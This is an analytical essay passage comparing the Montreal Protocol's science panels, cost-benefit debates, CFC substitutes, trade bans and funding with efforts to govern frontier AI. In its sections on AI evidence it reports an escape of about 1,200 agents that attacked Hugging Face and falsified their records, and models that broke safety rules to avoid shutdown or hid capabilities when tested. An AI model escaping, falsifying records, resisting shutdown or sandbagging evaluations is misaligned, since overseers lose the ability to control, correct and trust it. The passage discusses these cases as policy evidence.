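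The science panel is working on its latest assessment, described in *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* by NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere. The panel's four chairs are scientists from Britain, the United States and Rwanda, and hundreds of others write or review the text. The chairs and a steering committee of scientists choose the lead authors. According to NOAA's published timetable, the authors started drafting in early 2025 and sent two drafts to outside reviewers. In July 2026 they met in Geneva for five days to settle the executive summary. Governments receive this summary but do not vote on its wording.

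Governments have more control over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Governments and accredited organisations nominate its authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by governments chooses among the nominees. The authors write the chapters. Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, and all of them must accept it.

The ozone case helped shape the IPCC. In the 1980s a small, largely self-selected group of scientists assessed climate change. In the summer of 1987, Benedick recommended that the United States propose a formal international body like the one for ozone. Some officials in the Reagan administration who usually opposed environmental measures liked the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the science. Environmental groups disliked it for the same reason. Benedick believes most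 of the scientists have resisted political influence, as he had expected.

A government that has approved every line of a summary cannot easily dismiss it later, but any government can hold out for weaker wording. The ozone panels avoid this problem. They also have a more useful audience, because their readers are parties to a treaty and can tighten its limits. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, regard the parties' willingness to adapt to new knowledge from the panels as central to the protocol's success.

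### Known and unknown thresholds

Some kinds of uncertainty may damage cooperation more than others. Barrett argued that states would cooperate to avoid a catastrophe if they knew exactly at what point it would begin. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this argument in a laboratory game played by 400 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten.

Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a certain threshold, every player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and each pledged an amount, but they were free to break their pledges.

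When everyone knew the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. In each of the other two, a single player contributed far less than they had pledged. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded, so uncertainty about the severity of the catastrophe did no harm. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, every group failed. These groups bought 77 chips on average, after pledging about 158.

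The incentives explain most of this. With a known threshold of 150, a player whose last five chips complete the total spends €5 to avoid losing €15. With a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player on top of the usual €0.05. The ten players together gain €2 from a chip that costs €1, but the buyer gets only €0.20 of that, so does better by keeping the euro.

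The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the threshold lies in a range R chips wide, one more chip saves each player an expected 15/R euros. Buying it pays only if 15/R + 0.05 is at least 1, so R can be at most about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by comparing five ranges, with ten groups for each.

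| Where the threshold could lie | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145–155 game, the six groups that did not make escape certain still had at least a 30 per cent chance of it, while no group in the 140–160 game had any chance.

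Better science might narrow the range for a threshold partway through a real negotiation. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, simulated this with groups of six who paid into a common fund over ten rounds. At first the groups knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others between $108 and $132.

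The wider warning made little difference, but the narrower one raised contributions in the second half of the game. Seven of the ten groups given the narrower warning reached $120, the middle of the range, compared with three of the ten given no warning, though with so few groups that difference could be due to chance. Only two of the groups given the narrower warning contributed the $132 that would have made them safe, which would have cost each player $22 out of $40.

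The players in these games were students playing for a few euros, with no way to punish or reward one another, so governments may not behave as they did. The Montreal Protocol offers a partial check. The ozone layer had a threshold that nobody knew about. According to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 without any visible effect on ozone, and then the hole opened. Fear of crossing a known threshold therefore can't explain why governments cooperated. Barrett and Dannenberg credit the protocol's trade restrictions, which gave countries a reason to join regardless of what they thought about the danger.

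These experiments are a reason not to count on fear of catastrophe to hold an AI agreement together. Nobody knows how capable a model would have to be before its developers lost control of it, and there is no agreed scale for measuring how close a model is to that threshold. A single AI developer might also cross the threshold for everyone, whereas a careless player in the experiments could only fail to contribute.

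### The scientific panels on AI

Two international bodies now assess the evidence on AI. The 30 countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. A group of 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published it in January 2025, and a second edition followed in 2026.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they are to summarise existing research without recommending policies. Military uses of AI are outside their remit, which is a large gap if states are racing partly for military reasons.

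This panel combines features of the two older models. Its members are chosen politically, with the Secretary-General proposing a list and the General Assembly appointing them, but they control their own text, as the ozone scientists do. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) issued a preliminary report on which its members broadly agreed, though they did not each have to endorse every point. Governments discussed it in Geneva that month at a new annual forum of up to two days, but they have no treaty on frontier AI to tighten in response.

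The United States led the scientific work on ozone and pressed for strict controls, but it voted against appointing the AI panel. *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (Euronews, 2026) reports a vote of 117 to 2, with Paraguay also opposed and China and Russia in favour. The US representative, quoted by the Inquirer, said that the country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. Although two Americans sit on the panel, the US government has rejected this source of advice in advance. Its agreement matters most because, by the panel's estimate, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters.

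The preliminary report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to use. The ozone negotiators had a similar problem, but any country with the right instruments could measure the atmosphere. Much of the evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that build them, and those companies also design most of the safety tests. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may then hide what they can do.

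Experts also disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, the median estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 per cent, and more than a third of those who answered put it at 10 per cent or higher. In the invented example of two racing rivals, a difference of that size was enough to make a racing government hold back. When the preliminary report came out, Bengio, who is also one of the panel's chairs, made the more limited claim that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (United Nations, 2026).

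That claim is compatible with almost any estimate of the risk, and it may be the easiest one for experts to agree on. Whether it justifies restrictions depends on who has to prove what. It would strongly support them under a standard like the American one of 1977, which required only a reasonable expectation of harm, but it would do little to persuade a government that wanted proof of harm first.

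### Whether an AI incident could play the part of the ozone hole

The escape of about 1,200 OpenAI agents in 2026, which Trager describes, resembles the discovery of the ozone hole in some ways. Researchers had worried for years that AI systems might evade human control, much as chemists had worried about chlorine, and the escape gave them an example outside the laboratory. It did limited damage, as the hole had when scientists found it, so people could still learn from it. It might also change minds before anyone fully understood it. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol without knowing what had caused the hole, and they could decide that companies should contain AI systems better without a complete theory of why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

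The incident is much weaker evidence than the ozone hole. The hole came back every spring, so scientists could return with better instruments and test competing explanations. The AI agents escaped from one company's systems and falsified the records of what they had done. Outsiders cannot repeat the event, and the company will presumably fix the weakness that allowed it.

It is also less clear how to respond to the escape. Once scientists had traced the ozone hole to chlorine, the remedy was to stop producing the chemicals that released it. People might reasonably respond to the escaped agents by calling for stronger containers, better training, independent inspections or a halt to development. A sceptic could call the escape an ordinary security failure with an unusual cause. The ozone hole was already part of the harm people feared, whereas a theft of data is far from a catastrophe. If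 several more incidents pass without serious consequences, the public may even conclude that such events are manageable.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sees the incidents and experiments so far as part of a pattern. It reports growing evidence of agents violating their instructions, including laboratory cases in which models broke safety rules to avoid being shut down. A pattern is better evidence than a single escape, but investigators still have to establish its cause. The Antarctic expedition did this for ozone loss within months. To do the same for AI, independent investigators would need access to the logs and the model itself, so that they could rerun the agents under varied conditions and see what triggers the behaviour. At present, they could do this only with the company's permission.

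## The cost of restraint and the supply of substitutes

A government that accepts the evidence of a danger still has to decide whether removing it is worth the cost. One popular explanation of the Montreal Protocol's success is that phasing out CFCs cost little, because they were a small business and their makers already had replacements. If so, the protocol is a poor precedent for frontier AI, which looks expensive to restrain and has no obvious replacement.

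### What the cost-benefit figures count

Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) argues that the United States championed the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol largely because of their expected costs and benefits for Americans. The ozone estimates below come from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and are in billions of 1985 dollars. The Kyoto estimates are in billions of 1990 dollars, and Sunstein drew them from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

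| Effect on the United States | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| US meets Montreal's terms alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| US meets Kyoto's terms alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The benefits of protecting the ozone layer are mostly to health. EPA projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if CFC use fell by half. A total to 2165 depends heavily on how analysts value lives in the distant future. Sunstein's rough figures for the whole world, which build on a 1997 Canadian study, stop at 2060 and put the benefits at about $1.1 trillion, less than a third of EPA's estimate for the United States alone. The same calculation puts the world's costs at $235 billion, so CFC controls look like a bargain even on the much lower estimate.

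Kyoto's estimated benefit of $12 billion is small because the treaty would have done little to slow warming. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by 0.03°C by 2100, since it set no limits for China or India and required only modest cuts from other countries. The figure therefore applies to Kyoto, not to climate action in general. Sunstein wrote in 2012 that a sensible climate agreement would bring benefits far greater than its costs, according to Physics Today's *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012). Kyoto's cost estimate is also uncertain because it assumes that rich countries could trade emission permits with one another. It drops to $91 billion with worldwide trading and rises to $852 billion with none.

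Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, objected to how the climate estimates handle catastrophe. Nordhaus and Boyer assigned a probability to losing a quarter of the world's income and folded it into an average, so a possible enormous loss was counted as a modest certain one. Orszag and Dinan thought governments might do better to treat emission cuts as insurance. Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, called cost-benefit analyses of Kyoto too speculative to be meaningful and, having been a US official for most of the period, doubted that they had much influence. Magraw blamed a Congress hostile to regulation, an administration close to the oil industry and a Senate that had stopped approving environmental treaties. In 2001, President George W. Bush reportedly told one of Magraw's staff that he would not sign because it wouldn't be cool.

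Analysis did matter in the ozone case. In 1987 the White House budget office was resisting the strict controls that EPA wanted. A study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument by finding that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, whether one used industry's cost estimate or EPA's. But the $21 billion was a forecast, which could only come true if somebody developed substitutes for CFCs in the uses that still lacked them.

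### Why DuPont changed sides

A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont supplied about half the American market. When chemists first warned in the 1970s that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer, a DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the theory was purely speculative. Consumers took the warning more seriously and cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. The federal ban of 1978 then ended nearly all use of CFCs in American spray cans.

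CFC aerosols were easy to give up because a pump or a roll-on stick does the same job. CFCs were much harder to replace in refrigeration, foam and electronics cleaning. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes two expert studies from 1979 on how far the United States could reduce its CFC use at any price. The Rand Corporation put the largest possible cut at 25 per cent, and a National Academy of Sciences committee put it at 50 per cent. Some manufacturers had begun looking for replacements, but they stopped around 1981 because they expected the new chemicals to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and no customer would pay that while CFCs were legal.

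In 1986 DuPont endorsed an international freeze on CFC emissions, while maintaining that there was no imminent hazard. In March 1988, days after the Ozone Trends Panel blamed CFCs for the ozone hole, the company announced that it would stop making them.

Commercial advantage explains part of this. CFCs were not very profitable. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) cites figures showing that they brought in only 2.2 per cent of DuPont's revenue in 1986 and employed 0.9 per cent of its staff. DuPont was also better placed than most of its foreign rivals to develop replacements, and some Europeans suspected that American companies had already secretly done so. But this commercial motive depended on regulation, because a more expensive replacement was worth nothing to DuPont unless governments restricted the cheaper CFCs.

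DuPont wanted a treaty in particular because it feared rules that applied only to American companies. American producers had already lost their aerosol business while European ones kept theirs, and Congress had given the EPA the power to go further. DuPont warned that a phase-out needed to include as many countries as possible, or production would move to those outside it. A treaty would put its British rival, Imperial Chemical Industries, under the same limits.

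Sunstein thinks DuPont's public image probably mattered too. Liability is a weaker explanation. A company that kept selling a product it believed to cause cancer would risk lawsuits, but a patient could hardly have traced a tumour to one manufacturer's share of the chlorine in the stratosphere.

The science explains DuPont's 1988 decision better than its 1986 one, because in 1986 nobody had yet established what caused the ozone hole. Even in 1988, DuPont was giving up a product whose output the new treaty would soon halve. Most plausibly, existing and expected regulation had made CFCs a business worth leaving, and the panel's finding determined when DuPont left.

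### Whether the substitutes came before the treaty

Chemists had known since the 1930s about compounds that could replace CFCs. A molecule of CFC-12, a common refrigerant, contains two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does much less harm to ozone, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which contains no chlorine. But chemists did not know how to make most of these substitutes cheaply in bulk, whether they were toxic, or how to adapt existing equipment to them.

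Dugoua tested whether the treaty prompted this work by counting how often 14 candidate substitutes appeared in American patents and scientific articles. Because any rise after 1987 might reflect a general boom in chemical research, Dugoua compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but nothing to do with ozone. The comparison group was the 28 pollutants whose mentions had followed the most similar trend before the treaty.

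Before the treaty, each substitute was mentioned in an average of 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, each was mentioned in about 21 more a year than predicted from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400 per cent. Articles rose by more than 500 per cent. These figures count a patent three times if it names three substitutes. When Dugoua counted each document once and compared the substitutes as a group with a weighted blend of pollutants, the increases were about 135 per cent for patents and 180 per cent for articles. These lower estimates are still large, and they are safer to rely on.

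Dugoua found no rush to patent substitutes when the treaty made them valuable, which is evidence that companies had not been hiding finished inventions. Patenting climbed gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. Of the 566 firms that patented work on the substitutes after 1987, 87 per cent had never done so before. DuPont and another American producer, Allied, probably did have a head start, because within weeks of the signing they applied for patents that later inventors cited heavily, although most of their patents came later.

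The study is less conclusive about what caused the increase. The comparison group can rule out a general boom in chemistry, but not the effect of other news about ozone, such as the Ozone Trends Panel's report only six months after the signing. Dugoua partly addresses this by showing that patenting also took off for six substitutes with purely industrial uses, where consumers had little influence. The estimates also include the effects of the stricter limits that governments agreed in 1990 and 1992. Finally, 12 of the 14 molecules came from a December 1988 report, so the list may favour compounds that had attracted attention because of the treaty, though this problem is limited because few other compounds were chemically suitable.

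It is fair to conclude that governments signed before the replacements were ready, and that the prospect of binding limits did much to spur their development. Dugoua thinks this also explains how the treaty grew, because a modest first cut made companies innovate, which lowered the cost of the next cut and let governments agree to limits that had been out of reach in 1987. The process did not guarantee good substitutes. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) spare the ozone layer but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and the parties later had to restrict them too.

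### One use at a time

Thousands of factories learned to do without CFCs, but patents do not show how. In *Fixing the Climate* (2022), Charles Sabel and David Victor credit the way the protocol organised the search for substitutes. According to PlenaMata, a Brazilian environmental site, each of the protocol's technical committees dealt with one kind of use, such as solvents, refrigeration or aerosols. The committees reported to the panel that advises the treaty's parties on substitutes.

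The committees' members came mostly from companies that used CFCs. The organisers excluded the companies that made them until 1990, because negotiators distrusted those companies after years of obstruction. According to Issues in Science and Technology, firms sent their best engineers because the treaty's 50 per cent cut threatened their business and no firm could solve the problem alone. The committees had protection from antitrust law, which normally discourages competitors from planning together. Members also had conflicting interests, since a firm selling one replacement had good reason to challenge exaggerated claims for another, and customers objected if the change threatened to go too fast. The panel often advised, usually correctly, that reductions could go further than people had thought.

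In an interview about the book (Barbera and Sabel, 2023), Sabel explains why such arrangements need a threat. A regulator does not know what an industry could achieve, and the firms that do know have reason to keep quiet. If the regulator credibly threatens a demanding rule but offers to revise it in light of evidence, each firm hurries to talk before its competitors shape the rule. Sabel calls the threatened rule a "penalty default" and compares it to a judge's warning to a divorcing couple that the court will divide their property badly unless they work out something better themselves.

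Montreal was difficult at first. Sabel says experts at the time expected to find working substitutes for only about half of the products involved. This account does not show, however, that the committees would have worked without the threat. Issues in Science and Technology reports that where participants thought they could block further controls, few serious experts took part and the reports were poor.

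### Why the climate has been harder

Sabel and Victor want governments to tackle climate change the same way, sector by sector. California did something similar for cars by setting demanding emission standards years ahead and adjusting them as manufacturers learned. But steel, cement, farming and aviation each need a different solution, and Sabel accepts that removing carbon from the economy is vastly more complex than protecting the ozone layer.

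The losers are also more powerful, and an oil company, unlike DuPont, has little else to sell. The political scientist Jessica Green (2021) argues that experiments like those Sabel and Victor favour will achieve little until governments confront the conflict between winners and losers. Battistoni, in *We need political not technological innovation*, similarly wants more attention to spreading existing clean technologies in ways that build support for further action. Both objections are reasonable, but cheaper technology can itself weaken an incumbent by giving its customers an alternative.

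Clean energy has become much cheaper, but it took decades. The price of solar panels had already fallen by about 99 per cent between the mid-1970s and 2015, when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, so Paris cannot have started the fall. Early buyers, Japanese and German subsidies and Chinese mass production drove most of it. Paris may have sped it up by persuading investors that demand would last. This is hard to test because nearly every country joined, leaving few outsiders for comparison, and because governments were also subsidising clean industries to promote jobs and exports. Sabel and Victor regard Paris as at best an umbrella for efforts that others make, which seems about right on the available evidence.

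### What could replace a frontier model

Chemists found substitutes for CFCs because they could remove the chlorine and keep most of what made the gases good coolants. Whether AI developers can likewise remove what makes a model dangerous and keep what makes it useful depends on the kind of danger.

Misuse is difficult to separate from beneficial use. A model that can find software flaws to repair them can also find them to break in. Developers can restrict access to this skill, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but a model without it could not help defenders find flaws either.

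Substitution is a more promising way to address loss of control. A model with all the abilities of today's best ones that reliably stayed within its instructions would resemble HFC-134a, a refrigerant that worked in existing equipment with fairly minor changes. Customers would lose nothing by switching and might well prefer it. Nobody yet knows how to build such a model, or how to prove that a given model will stay within its instructions. CFC makers in 1987 had a short list of candidate molecules and needed to work out how to manufacture and use them, whereas AI developers have no comparable list.

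Narrower systems already exist. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is very useful to biologists and cannot plan a cyberattack. Hospitals and banks could probably meet many of their needs with specialised tools. But people pay for frontier models largely because one system can work on contracts, spreadsheets and faulty software, and can also handle problems that nobody anticipated. States have another reason to want the most capable system, since a rival may have it, whereas refrigerator owners gained nothing from having a more powerful coolant than their neighbours.

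Slowing a model's release gives defenders time to prepare, but it leaves users without a substitute in the meantime, and the company can still use the unreleased model to speed up its own research.

Whether delay is worthwhile depends on the benefits forgone and the risk avoided. Suppose that waiting a year costs the world 3 per cent of one year's output, because medicines arrive later and people work more slowly, and that a catastrophe would cost ten years' output. Waiting is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.3 percentage points, which is 3 per cent divided by ten. If waiting costs ten times as much, it has to lower the chance by more than 3 points. These figures are invented, and the ten-year figure is especially hard to defend because a disaster that killed everyone would have no sensible price. The calculation also ignores how costs and benefits are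 distributed. The United States would bear much of the cost of slowing its own companies, while everyone would benefit from the lower risk, which is closer to Kyoto's position in Sunstein's table than to Montreal's.

Committees like those that worked on CFCs could help lower the cost of restraint. Groups of hospitals, banks and software firms could establish which tasks need a frontier model, and engineers from rival developers could compare methods for containing agents. But developers would have little reason to share what they know unless they expected a binding limit, and even less if they thought a rival might use it to win the race.

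### Whether AI companies are making DuPont's turn

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter. They wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then exceed anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

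The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, had recently called for an international body to set standards for new models, and Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the proposal.

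The headline on Gold's report overstates what the employees requested. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they wanted mechanisms ready for later use, not a slower pace now, so people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was. The signers' comments show how much they disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. Companies that did so might need the kind of antitrust protection that the CFC committees had.

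The situation resembles DuPont's in 1986. DuPont also faced competitors who would take its customers if it acted alone, and it also asked for international rules. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter*, said that individual companies and countries have an interest in going as fast as they can even when humanity does not. A sceptic could add that leading companies may gain from rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet, as DuPont stood to gain from a ban on a product that others also made. That would be a reason to examine the details of any rules they propose, but it would not make the rules useless, just as DuPont's mixed motives did not stop its support from helping.

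The AI employees have gone further than DuPont did by describing the danger as real, while DuPont was still denying any imminent hazard. But DuPont had a replacement to develop and sell, and CFCs were a small share of its revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all of their money from frontier models and have nothing else to sell if governments restrict those models. Google and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising, could better afford a limit.

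Within two years of backing a freeze, DuPont also committed to leaving the CFC business. The employees' letter contains no date, no limit on capability or computing power, and no promise by any company to stop if the others do.

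## Trade restrictions and payments that brought countries in

A company that accepts limits at home will lose customers if foreign factories can keep selling without limits. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol tried to prevent this by restricting trade with countries outside the treaty, and in 1990 the parties also agreed to pay developing countries' costs of complying. These measures probably help explain why the protocol has 198 parties, while Barrett's model, which doesn't include the measures, predicts only a few.

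### The trade article

Article 4 of the protocol restricts trade with non-parties (original wording in UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Article 4*). From January 1990, a year after the protocol came into force, parties had to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export them to non-parties. Developed countries still could, but they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their own consumption, so each tonne exported to a non-party used up a tonne of their own allowance. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) points out that this gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join. Later amendments banned these exports outright.

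The parties then extended the restrictions to products containing the chemicals. Their list, which took effect in May 1992, covered car air conditioners, refrigerators, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and some ingredients for making foam. Parties that had not objected to the list had a year to stop importing these goods from non-parties.

Article 4 also raised the possibility of banning products made with CFCs that no longer contained any. In the 1980s these ranged from electronics to flash-frozen food. The parties had five years to decide whether a ban was feasible. Their technical panel reported in 1993 that traces of the chemicals would be very expensive to find in some products and impossible in others, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17*, the parties agreed that a ban was not feasible "at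 this stage", and they never adopted one.

A country outside the treaty could avoid all these bans if it met the same limits as the members and supplied data to prove it. The bans therefore penalised uncontrolled production and use of the chemicals rather than refusal to join.

Duncan Brack, who studied the trade measures, found that negotiators later disagreed about their purpose. Some thought the main aim was to get as many countries as possible to join. Others thought it was to stop CFC manufacturers from moving to countries without limits, and that wider membership was a side effect. A ban that keeps factories from moving is worth enforcing even if it never persuades anyone to join, so outsiders can more easily believe that members will enforce it.

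### How membership can tip

Trade restrictions can make joining more attractive as membership grows, which reverses the usual free-riding problem. Suppose there are ten states, trade with each partner is worth 1.5 to a state, and joining a treaty costs 6. Members and non-members cannot trade with each other. This ban is much harsher than Montreal's, which covered only certain chemicals and products, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. If *k* other states are members, a state that joins gets 1.5*k* − 6. If it stays out, it trades with the remaining outsiders and gets 1.5(9 − *k*).

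| Other states already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 13.5 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 9 |
| 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 0 |

Each of the ten states gains by joining once seven others have joined, but loses by joining earlier. If no state has joined, none wants to go first. If all ten have joined, a state that left would save 6 but lose trade worth 13.5. Both outcomes are stable, so the ten states could end up with a universal treaty or no treaty.

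An entry threshold can spare countries the early losses. Suppose the treaty takes effect only when eight states have ratified it. The first seven lose nothing by ratifying, because no cuts or bans apply until an eighth ratifies. The eighth knows that the last two will then want to join, so it is choosing between no treaty, which gives it 13.5, and full membership, which gives it 7.5 plus the value it places on a protected ozone layer. It will ratify if it values that protection at more than the 6 it gives up by joining.

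The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states or regional organisations that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 16*. The consumption requirement made sense because a country deciding whether to join cares how large a market it would lose by staying out, and eleven small states would have offered a very small one. Parties to the treaty already made up most of the market when the import ban began.

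### Why China and India held out

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* shows that the original protocol let developing countries delay each cut by ten years, as long as they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. This limit was generous enough that China, with 1.1 billion people, could have used about 330,000 tonnes a year, seven times its 1986 consumption and not far below that of the United States. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic study of the protocol, calls the grace period a cause of instability in the agreement.

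Neither China nor India was willing to join on these terms. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, reports that industrialised countries had less than a quarter of the world's population when the protocol was signed, but used 88 per cent of the CFCs. Both governments thought the countries responsible for the damage should pay to repair it. The two countries could also withstand a trade ban more easily than most others, because by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four.

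China wanted a deal and proposed an international fund, paid for entirely by industrialised countries, that would supply substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals free of charge. China's refrigerator makers needed access to foreign markets and new technology. Its scientists were worried about the ozone layer, and its environmental agency expected to gain staff, training and influence by managing the money.

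India was more reluctant. Two thirds of the businesses using the chemicals there were small or informal, and the government did not know how to find them all, let alone convert them. Officials also feared that India would depend on foreign companies for substitutes that the treaty might phase out a few decades later. They wanted the technology to make substitutes at home, which Western manufacturers were reluctant to hand over because they held the patents.

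In London in 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs". These are the extra costs of complying with the treaty, such as converting a refrigerator factory to another coolant. The parties set aside $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and another $80 million to cover China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had asked for technology to be transferred free of charge, but the final wording promised transfers on "fair and most favourable conditions".

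### Whether the threat or the money did more

The timing suggests that payments mattered more than trade restrictions. The treaty included trade bans from 1987, but according to the OECD, very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the London meeting, and membership grew rapidly afterwards. Pfluger concludes that payments were the main reason China and India joined, although the threat of losing trade also influenced India.

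South Korea is the best evidence that the threat of trade restrictions worked. It made 52 per cent of its own CFCs in 1990, up from 36 per cent a year earlier, and could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected converting its industry to cost much more than the Fund would pay. But its electronics exports were worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the treaty's trade provisions threatened its access to American and European markets. It joined in 1992. Much of its worry was probably about a possible ban on goods made with CFCs, which the parties abandoned as unworkable in 1993. If so, the prospect of a ban helped to bring in an important country because nobody yet knew that the ban could not be enforced.

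Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives most of the credit to the trade restrictions. The import bans became binding in 1990, so the paper's claim that members never had to impose them is not quite right. But the main producers soon joined, which left little trade for the bans to stop.

The threat's effect is hard to measure, because a lack of punishment could mean either that the threat worked or that nobody cared about it. Timing can sometimes settle the question. Barrett describes how the United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002 and kept them after the World Trade Organization ruled against it. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida oranges, to begin in December 2003, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before that date. The ozone case has no such deadline, and several things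 changed at once. By 1992, South Korea could also expect some aid, a ten-year delay and help with new technology, while multinational companies were making clear that CFCs had no future.

Evidence from later decisions is suggestive at best. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries that liberalised their trade tended to ratify the protocol's amendments faster. This may be because they had more trade to lose, or because governments that open their markets are keener on international agreements of all kinds.

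The two measures may also have depended on each other. In the example with ten states, if the others paid a state's whole joining cost of 6, it would gain by joining once five others were in, instead of seven. Payments to a few large countries can therefore raise membership to the point where the rest join to protect their trade. The OECD gives much the same account of Montreal but accepts that nobody can separate the two effects. This account fits the dates better than one based on the threat of trade restrictions alone, and explains why South Korea joined when the Fund would not cover its costs.

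### The Fund's size and its 2026 replenishment

By November 2023, countries had contributed $5 billion to the Fund, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). Seven developing countries and seven others sit on its executive committee, and a decision needs a majority in each group, so neither donors nor recipients can control the money alone.

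The Fund now has to pay for replacing HFCs as well as the remaining ozone-depleting substances. Before the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, their technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to the news site allAfrica. The parties agreed on $695 million, little more than half the lower figure. Only $360 million of this is new money, with the other $335 million carried over, allAfrica reports. For 2024 to 2026 the parties provided a record $965 million, according to the Rwandan news site KT Press.

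The Fund had been slow to spend the money it had, so donors have not necessarily lost interest. A year earlier, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had called the underspending a missed opportunity (EIA, 2025). But a developing country that accepted limits because others would pay now has some reason to worry about whether they will. Payments are a weaker incentive in this respect because donors have to keep renewing them, while a trade ban stays in force unless the parties repeal it.

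### Trade and payments in climate policy

The Paris Agreement contains no trade penalty, so the United States did not lose access to any member's market by leaving it.

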